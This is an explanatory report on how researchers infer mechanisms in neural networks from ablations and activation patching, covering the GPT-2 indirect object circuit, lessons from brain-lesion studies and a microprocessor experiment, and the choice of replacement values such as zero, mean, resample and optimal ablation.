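# Inferring mechanism from ablations and interventions on neural network components

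## How researchers remove and replace parts of a network

Ablation and activation patching are two experiments for studying how a trained neural network produces its output. In an ablation, a researcher removes the contribution of one part of the network and observes how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher instead replaces that part's activations with those it produces when the network processes a different input. Both are basic tools of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers use the results to infer which parts of a network carry out a behaviour and what each part contributes. They disagree about how far the results support these inferences, and most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

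### A network whose parts add up

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. In a transformer each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then adds further vectors to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Every layer computes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, which in the field's vocabulary is "reading" and "writing". For layer *l* the update is

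z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z is the residual stream at one token position, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network made of neurons. Attention heads move information: a head takes something from the stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another. The heads of a layer work independently of each other and their outputs simply add. An MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

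Here, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space. Its activation is the value it takes on a given input. Because the residual stream is a sum, what a component writes can affect the output both directly, as a term in the final sum, and indirectly, through later components that read it and change what they write.

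Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal experiments. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the graph of a network's computations as its causal graph. Each activation is a variable, and a known function computes its value from earlier variables. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for Z with the constant z′, and everything downstream then runs as usual. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that language models don't have this problem, since a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention. The researcher also knows every parameter and can read every activation. But the graph contains an enormous number of parameters, and none is labeled with its role. Researchers can therefore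 measure the effect of an intervention exactly, but their description of what the component was doing is open to doubt.

### Ablation, patching, and the two directions of patching

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output with a value meant to remove its contribution. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on an unrelated input. Some papers call ablation a knockout.

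Activation patching is more selective than deleting a component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt encode several things, including that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting a component that carries any of these could spoil the answer. To isolate the landmark, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out components that track the language. Because patching tests only the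 difference between two inputs, it misses components that treat both alike, however much the task depends on them.

The clean input is the one on which the behaviour occurs, and the corrupted input is the comparison. Noising means putting corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising means putting clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it.

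They give a made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word vectors. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. A researcher who ran only the denoising experiment might wrongly conclude that the neuron is the whole circuit.

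### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-studied case is a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, with the names in both orders and with random first names, places and objects.

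For comparison, they used what they call the ABC distribution. These sentences keep the same templates, and so the same grammar, but contain three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Because no name appears twice, no single name is the obvious answer.

Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure because components add to logits much as they add to the residual stream, and because it cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that promotes names in general.

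The logit difference also makes three kinds of effect easy to separate. In a hypothetical network, head A adds 2 to the logit difference, a later head B adds 1, and everything else adds 1. Head B reads A's output and adds 2 instead of 1 when A's contribution is missing.

| Run | A | B | Rest | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| A ablated, B recomputed (total effect) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
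| A ablated, B held at its intact value (direct effect) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A intact, B set to the value it takes when A is ablated (indirect effect) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | +1 |

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, here a loss of 1, although A was contributing 2. The change in B offsets part of the damage, which is an instance of self-repair. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total in this example because the contributions add, but in a real network the effects may not sum this way.

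Causal mediation analysis uses the terms "total effect" and "direct effect" differently. There, the cause is a change of input, and the component is a mediator, an intermediate step between cause and outcome. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias by changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to about 13.1. Their total effect measures this whole change. Their indirect effect through a neuron measures the change when the sentence still has "nurse" but the neuron takes the value it has for "man". The total effect of altering a component, as McGrath and colleagues use the term, is therefore roughly the indirect effect through that component in mediation papers. In this report, "total" and "direct" refer to changes made to a component, as in the table.

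### The circuit and its heads

A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out one task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, it finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

| Group | Heads | Role in the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the token after it |
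| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the score of the right answer |
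| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little normally, but take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a variant in which one head's altered activation reaches only a chosen target while the other attention heads stay frozen. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that acted directly on the logits, then the heads that acted on those, and so on.

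Besides patching, the researchers used attention patterns and the heads' weights as evidence for the roles. The name movers placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The researchers also passed the vectors of names through each head's weights and checked whether the same name came out among the five highest logits. It did in over 95 per cent of cases for the name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

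Researchers used patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads transmit. They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that changed the subject's position, its identity, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". So these heads transmit mostly a pointer to a place in the sentence and, to a lesser degree, the name itself.

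The circuit covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs in their main experiments. In a preliminary check, the model still performed well when they removed any one MLP after the first layer, but it could not do the task when they removed all of them together.

They tested the whole circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over ABC sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. Other work defines faithfulness differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, measures it as the divergence between the full network's and the circuit's next-token probabilities.

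A circuit can be highly faithful and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one of 13 heads that left out the backup and negative name movers. The cruder circuit's logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, a closer match than their own circuit achieved, though they considered their own the better explanation. They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did so when the heads were picked at random or by group, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

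Despite these gaps, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes this circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviours.

### The inference under examination

Researchers infer that a part of a network does a particular job because changing that part changed the output. They measure the change on particular inputs, with a particular replacement value and metric, but the conclusion is much broader. Calling an attention head a "name mover" describes what it computes and implies something about its behavior on sentences nobody has tested.

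Wang and colleagues tested one such prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose wrongly more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, though the researchers conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

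Researchers also draw the negative version of the inference, from "removing this part changed nothing" to "this part plays no role". The two versions can fail in a number of ways:

- Two components may each be sufficient for the output, so that deleting either changes nothing and both look idle. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that standard interventions miss such causes systematically.
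- Later components may make up for a deletion, as the backup name movers did when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once.
- A component's score may depend on the state of the other components, in which case, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues show, individual scores need not predict the effect of altering a group.
- A may affect B, and B the output, without A having any effect on the output, so a chain of local results does not establish an end-to-end cause (Mueller makes this point too).
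- A component may supply something that later layers need for almost any task, such as a roughly constant background value, and its removal then breaks a behaviour in which it has no special part.
- The replacement may put the network into an off-distribution state, one that no ordinary input would produce, and the output may then reflect the disruption more than the normal computation.
- The intervention may be fat-handed, meaning that it changes other causes of the output besides its target.
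- A different comparison input or metric may give a different list of important components.
- A circuit may fit only the sentences used to find it: in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the faithfulness of indirect object circuits in GPT-2 shifts when the test sentences have another form.
- Faithfulness may favour the worse of two candidate circuits, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports even for circuits of equal size from the same search method.
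- An edit may succeed in changing a behaviour at a place in the network where the behaviour does not normally arise.

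## Lesion evidence in neuroscience and in a microprocessor

Doctors have inferred what parts of the brain do from the abilities patients lose after brain damage since at least 1861, when Paul Broca traced a man's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. Later researchers deliberately made lesions in animals. Most of the difficulties with ablating parts of a neural network first arose in this work, and neuroscientists had debated them for decades before language models existed.

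### Dissociations and what they assume

In a single dissociation, a patient with a lesion fails at task A but still does well at task B. The patient may fail at A only because it is harder, so the result does not show that the damaged region does something that A requires and B does not. If both tasks require general attention, for example, and A requires more of it, a mild loss of attention will impair A first.

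In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued for a stricter standard, the double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs A and spares B while another impairs B and spares A. Tim Shallice's book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) explains why this is better evidence. Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource, and having more of it never worsens performance on either task. If patient 1 does better than patient 2 on A, and patient 2 does better than patient 1 on B, then each must have more of the resource than the other. This is impossible, so no single resource explains the pattern, whichever task is harder. The argument requires each patient to outperform the other on one task, not just to have a different best task.

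Ruling out a single resource still doesn't establish two separate modules. Shallice himself listed other architectures that could produce the same pattern, such as a continuous processing space in which neighbouring regions overlap. Both kinds of dissociation also assume that damage only removes function, that the undamaged parts keep working as before, and that the patients' brains were organised in the same way before the injury. The last assumption holds automatically for an ablated network, but the other two may not.

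Karl Lashley doubted that functions had particular places in the brain. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he removed varying amounts of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. The rats' errors rose with the amount of cortex he removed, and the location made little difference, a result he called mass action. Critics answered that a maze is a poor test of localisation, since a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. Larger lesions take away more of these abilities, so specialised regions could also produce Lashley's result. The same caution applies when ablations are tested on a broad benchmark on which a network can succeed in several ways.

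In 1961, Richard Gregory argued that the effect of removing a part does not by itself establish the part's function. Removing one of several resistors from a radio may make it howl, but it does not follow that the resistor's function was to suppress howls. The fault shows how the remaining parts behave without the missing one, so describing the missing part's function as the opposite of the fault can be badly wrong. To describe the resistor's function correctly, one needs to know how the radio works.

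Martha Farah (1994) challenged what she called the locality assumption, that undamaged parts keep working as they did before. One of her examples was a network that she and James McClelland had built to explain why some patients lose knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of tools and furniture. The network stored visual and functional properties in separate groups of units, with no group reserved for living things. Visual properties made up a much larger share of what it stored about living things than about nonliving things, so damage to the visual units impaired knowledge of living things most. This damage also impaired the network's knowledge of the functional properties of living things, although the functional units were intact, because those units normally relied on support from the visual ones.

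### A double dissociation without separate modules

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) discusses two patients with reading disorders. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. By the usual reasoning, this pattern implies that the brain handles abstract and concrete words separately.

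Plaut's network learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. It also had a clean-up loop, which moved a rough first guess at the meaning towards the nearest meaning it had learned. Concrete words had more features in their meanings than abstract ones, so the loop was better at correcting errors in them. When Plaut damaged the pathway from spelling, the network made more errors on abstract words, because the loop could still correct many concrete ones. When he damaged the loop, the network made more errors on concrete words, because it had come to rely on the loop to process them. Together, the two lesions gave a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words, even though all words went through the same units and the network had no module for either kind.

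He also found that random lesions at the same site and of the same severity could have opposite effects, with some impairing performance more on abstract words and others more on concrete words. This is a problem for a field that builds arguments on unusual individual patients. If neurologists see hundreds of patients and publish the cases with the most selective deficits, they may be publishing the tails of a random distribution.

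Defenders of the inference have two replies. First, where the average effect depended on the site, the two sites did have different jobs, so the double dissociation correctly revealed a division of labour, although the division was between a pathway and a clean-up loop rather than between kinds of words. Second, the opposite effects at a single site may be an artefact of small networks, in which a few connections can matter a great deal. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) damaged small networks that had learned two tasks and considered how the results would scale. They later concluded that networks that spread both tasks over all their units give only single dissociations once such small-scale artefacts are avoided. This conclusion is not a proof, and one counterexample would overturn it. Chater came to believe that double dissociation cannot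 serve as a general rule for finding modules. He thought lesion data could still help eliminate theories, because if a whole class of models cannot reproduce even a single dissociation, that counts against the class.

*Commentary on Thomas* lists other models besides Plaut's in which a single interactive system accounts for a double dissociation, including the one between regular and irregular past tenses. Someone ablating a network can easily apply the lesson about sampling by repeating a lesion hundreds of times and looking at the whole distribution. The lesson about labels is harder to apply, because a selective deficit shows only that the damaged part matters more for one set of inputs than another. The experimenter chose those sets, and the network may divide its work differently.

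### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) directly tested the locality assumption in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. Rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. Kawai and colleagues (2015) had already shown, in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, that trained rats keep this skill when they lose their motor cortex. In that study, the trained rats moved as they had before the loss from the first day of testing, while rats that lost motor cortex before training never learned the sequence.

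Otchy and colleagues then silenced a much smaller volume of motor cortex in five trained rats by injecting 100 nanolitres of muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The rats' performance fell sharply. Even the rat on the weakest dose was severely impaired, yet it performed normally ten days after the researchers later destroyed its motor cortex. Stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill in another five rats. The small, temporary interventions therefore impaired performance more than the large, permanent lesions did. Practice cannot explain the difference, because the lesioned rats had no practice between the operation and their test.

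The researchers found the reason in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory input to another called HVC, which generates the timing of the song. Five finches with Nif destroyed on both sides resumed singing two days later and sang much as before. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five others, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babble of young birds. Injections 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug leaking into HVC was not the cause.

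To track the first hours after a lesion, the team destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four of 11 birds that lost more than 80 per cent of the area, HVC's background activity collapsed, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. These birds began singing again after about 1.3 hours, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third, apart from the ordinary drift of such recordings. A computer model suggested how the song could degrade and recover. Without input from Nif, many simulated HVC neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and the chain of activity that drives the song broke off early. When the neurons could lower their thresholds to restore their usual activity, the chain ran to the end again.

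Otchy and colleagues call a circuit *permissive* for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the circuit's activity while it is happening but gets no essential information from it. They call a circuit *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. They consider Nif permissive for a song the bird already knows. An older term, diaschisis, refers to the temporary effect of a local lesion on distant parts of the brain.

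Ablating a network without retraining it resembles the sudden silencing. Training fitted the later layers to the inputs they normally receive, and the ablation abruptly changes those inputs without changing the weights. Even a large drop in performance doesn't show whether the missing component was doing the computation or only keeping later components in a range where they could do theirs.

A finch's downstream neurons recover within days of a lesion, but a network with frozen weights has no such lasting recovery. Its later components can respond to an ablation within the same run, which produces self-repair, but they do not readjust from one run to the next. The closest equivalent to a lasting lesion is an ablation followed by further training. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed filters from the image classifier VGG-19 and then trained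 it further. Most of the lost accuracy returned within a single round of training, even with up to 80 per cent of the filters in one layer gone. But this training gave the classifier practice on the task, which Otchy and colleagues had deliberately withheld from their animals, so the classifier may have learned a new solution, whereas the finches recovered an old one.

However, researchers can run controls on a neural network that are not possible in an animal. They can alter exactly one component, without a drug spreading into neighbouring tissue, and can measure that component's direct effect separately from its indirect effects.

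Permanent lesions can mislead too, because an animal that recovers may have found another way to do what the lost cells did. HVC is essential for song, yet when researchers used a toxin to permanently silence its inhibitory neurons, finches' songs deteriorated quickly and then recovered over several weeks, as reviewers of *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* describe. Redundancy can also hide an area's role. The review *Methods matter* discusses two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent loss of either one causes only temporary deficits, while loss of both causes lasting ones. One remedy is to lesion many combinations of areas and average each area's contribution, as methods based on Shapley values do.

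### Removing every transistor from a chip

Nobody can check conclusions from brain lesions against a known right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of all 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation of the chip to run games.

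The "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers removed each transistor in turn and recorded whether the simulated chip could still start each game.

| Effect of removing one transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 | 11% |

Some of the 385 transistors are necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist who found that one lesion stops Donkey Kong but spares Space Invaders, and that another does the reverse, would have a double dissociation and might report an area specialized for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call their own finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders and registers, that serve whatever program is running. A lesion stops only one game when that game's start-up code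 depends on an operation the other two don't need, and testing a fourth game could give a different list of transistors. The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect are no easier to interpret, since starting three games uses only part of what the chip can do.

A microprocessor differs from a trained network in where task-specific information is stored. Each game is a program stored outside the chip, so a general-purpose processor could not contain parts specific to one game. A trained network's weights store what it has learned about each task, so it could contain specialised parts. But lesions appeared to reveal game-specific parts even in the chip, so the same result in a network is weak evidence that such parts exist.

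Another objection, from the NeuWrite West blog post *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is that a processor either crashes or runs, whereas removing neurons tends to change behaviour subtly, so one might learn more from lesions in brains than in chips. Language models are closer to brains in this respect, and a graded measure such as the logit difference detects changes far too small to alter the answer. But the Donkey Kong mistake is still possible with a graded measure, because a component can have a large, selective effect on one task while performing a general operation.

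One can also object that single transistors are too small to have functions that anyone would describe in terms of games. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something as large as the whole graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, but they deny that this would amount to understanding. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems share damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

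Jonas and Kording attribute much of the problem with their lesion results to the behaviours they chose. They suggest that lesions might have given more meaningful results if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. The indirect object task partly follows this suggestion, since its sentences differ only in a few respects that the experimenter controls. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains, which are far more parallel and, in mammals, far more specialised. However, they see little reason to expect methods that fail on a simple, deterministic, fully accessible chip to do better on a brain.

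### From brain imaging to language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied two methods from neuroscience to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024): lesioning, and a procedure for finding the brain's language areas. In that procedure, a person in a scanner reads sentences and strings of non-words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. The researchers gave language models 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings, each 12 items long, and recorded every unit in the output of every layer. Llama 3 8B has 131,072 such units, 4,096 in each of its 32 layers. They ranked the units with a t-test, which compares the difference between the two conditions with the variation within them, and called the top 1 per cent or less the model's language network.

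They then ablated these units in ten models and, as a control, ablthe same number of other units chosen at random. Before ablation, all the models they used as illustrations continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing 1 per cent of units at random changed at most a word or two, while removing the language units made the models produce gibberish. On three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding, ablating as little as 0.125 per cent of units had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) if they were language units and a small one (0.1) if they were chosen at random.

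Gregory's warning applies to the gibberish. Mistral 7B, one of the models, repeated the word "fool" after the lesion, but that doesn't mean its language units exist to prevent that word. The use of random units as a control is also questionable. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few outlier units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even recording their values imprecisely ruins performance. If the selection included some of these units, zeroing them would ruin the model's performance whether or not they had anything to do with language, and a random sample would usually miss them. This objection is not decisive, because a t-test does not favour units merely for having large activations. But ablating units with activations of similar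 size would have been a better control than ablating random ones.

The language lesion also showed only half of a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units cannot understand the question, so it fails every task posed in words, including arithmetic. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason.

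When the same researchers used brain-imaging procedures for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs, they found specialised units in only a few models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up in 11 language models and five models that also process images, and added the units with the lowest activation as another control. Ablating the selected units did no significantly greater harm than ablating either control group, and on a mathematics benchmark, ablating the low-activation units did more harm than ablating the selected ones. Ablating units chosen with arithmetic problems also damaged reasoning about beliefs more than ablating units chosen with stories about beliefs. A unit can respond strongly to a task without the output depending on it, so imaging and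 lesions can disagree.

Selecting neurons by their estimated effect on the answer gives a much clearer division. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. They paired each problem with a slightly different one that had a different answer. To approximate the effect of patching each MLP neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that neuron. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task during another task and measured the loss of accuracy.

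| Domain whose neurons were replaced | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation for every pair of domains, averaged over many tasks, so it doesn't depend on a few lucky lesions. The tiny effect of the language neurons on other domains may be partly due to the design, because an arithmetic problem and its twin have the same grammar, and patching misses neurons that respond the same way to both. Han and colleagues report similar results when they replaced the activations with averages or zeros, which suggests that the design is not the main reason.

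They interpret the pattern as the same modular organisation that neuroscientists find in the human brain. Plaut's network is a reason to be careful with the word "modular", since tasks in one domain share vocabulary and subject matter as well as a kind of reasoning. They checked whether these similarities could explain the pattern by testing GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary alone does not seem to produce the finer divisions. Hanna and colleagues had found less clear divisions in five smaller models, where circuits for different grammatical tasks had little more in common with each other than with circuits for reasoning and factual recall, although a circuit for one grammatical task could often perform another. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*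 (2026) also argues against a close match with the brain, on the grounds that the symptoms of human language loss reflect how the human brain happens to be organised.

An experiment on Chinese and English shows most clearly how much lesion results depend on the way neurons are selected. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports lesions of the neurons most selective for each language in 17 models, with neurons ranked by their estimated effect on the output. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. When neurons were ranked by the size of their activations instead, in nine models, the Chinese result held in seven and the English result also held in seven.

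## Deleting one component: what the replacement value removes

Deleting a component from a neural network means replacing its output with another value, because the later layers still need a number to calculate with. Using zero is the same as leaving the component's term out of the residual stream, but this can give the later layers an unusual input. If a head always writes a value near 50, the later layers normally receive that 50, and a stream without it is as unusual as one with an extra 50.

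Zero works as an "off" signal only in a network that has learned to treat it as one. Some networks learn this through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that zero ablation is a fair measure of lost information in these networks. However, they expect dropout to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the network harder to interpret. Retraining an existing network with dropout would also produce a different network from the one under study.

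### Four common replacements

In the table, A(x) is the component's value on the input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from a set the researcher chooses.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What it removes | What it leaves | False signal it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including any constant part | Nothing | A value the component may never take |
| Mean | The average of A(X′) over the set | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set | An average that matches no real input |
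| Resample | A(X′) for one random X′ | Whatever is specific to x | Whatever x and X′ have in common | Details of the wrong input |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + Z, where Z is random | Some detail, depending on the size of Z | A blurred copy of A(x) | Random combinations of values |

Suppose a component has the value 51 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 49 when it is plural, and the two are equally common. On a singular sentence, zero ablation changes the value by 51, although only 1 of that reflects grammatical number. Mean ablation sets the value to 50, which removes the information about grammatical number and keeps the rest. Resampling sets it to 51 or 49 with equal probability, so half the time the later layers receive the value for a plural subject. Adding noise might give 47 or 54, but the average over many runs is still 51, so some information about grammatical number remains.

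Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zero or noise ablation. Both keep activations closer to their usual range, and both delete only what varies across the chosen inputs, much as patching tests only the difference between two inputs. What they delete therefore depends on which inputs are chosen. If every sentence in the set had a singular subject, the mean in the example would be 51 and mean ablation would delete nothing. Li and Janson ran into this problem when they averaged activations separately at each token position. Only the longest sentences reach the last positions, and an average over a single sentence is that sentence's own activation. They solved this by pooling the later positions.

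The mean can also mislead. Suppose a component outputs 0 and 100 equally often, and a later neuron responds only to values near 50. Mean ablation sets the component to 50, which activates the neuron even though no real input would. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if everything after the component is linear in its value, the component's value is independent of how strongly the later layers respond to it, and the error is a squared distance. Real networks are far from linear, and the mean can be an arbitrarily bad replacement in them.

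Resampling has a different weakness. A component's value at one position often reflects the words around it, so a value from a sentence with another structure may be inconsistent with the rest of the stream. Li and Janson found relatively low losses from resampling on a task whose sentences all follow one template, and relatively high losses on the indirect object task, which uses several templates.

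### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* removes information that later layers were using. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or has to combine contradictory signals.

Removing a component's information can do much less damage than replacing it with wrong information. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the classifier can at best give each label a probability of one half. Its loss, measured as the divergence from its original prediction, is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. For a classifier that is 99 per cent sure, the two losses are about 0.64 and 4.5. In both cases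 the component no longer carries any information about the actual input, so the difference in loss comes entirely from how the replacement value affects the later layers.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X; A = a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X; A = a) is its output with the component held at a, L is the difference between the two, and E is the average over the task's inputs. The search for a* uses gradient descent, starting from the mean.

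Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower one, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of different constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of optimal ablation is due entirely to spoofing.

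They compared the methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and MLP in turn. They also included what they call counterfactual ablation, which patches in activations from the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
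| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better constant than zero would have avoided about 89 per cent of the damage from zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranks components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so it affects which components look important, not only how important they look. The scores of whole circuits also change with the replacement value. Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the median component but differ eightfold on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap.

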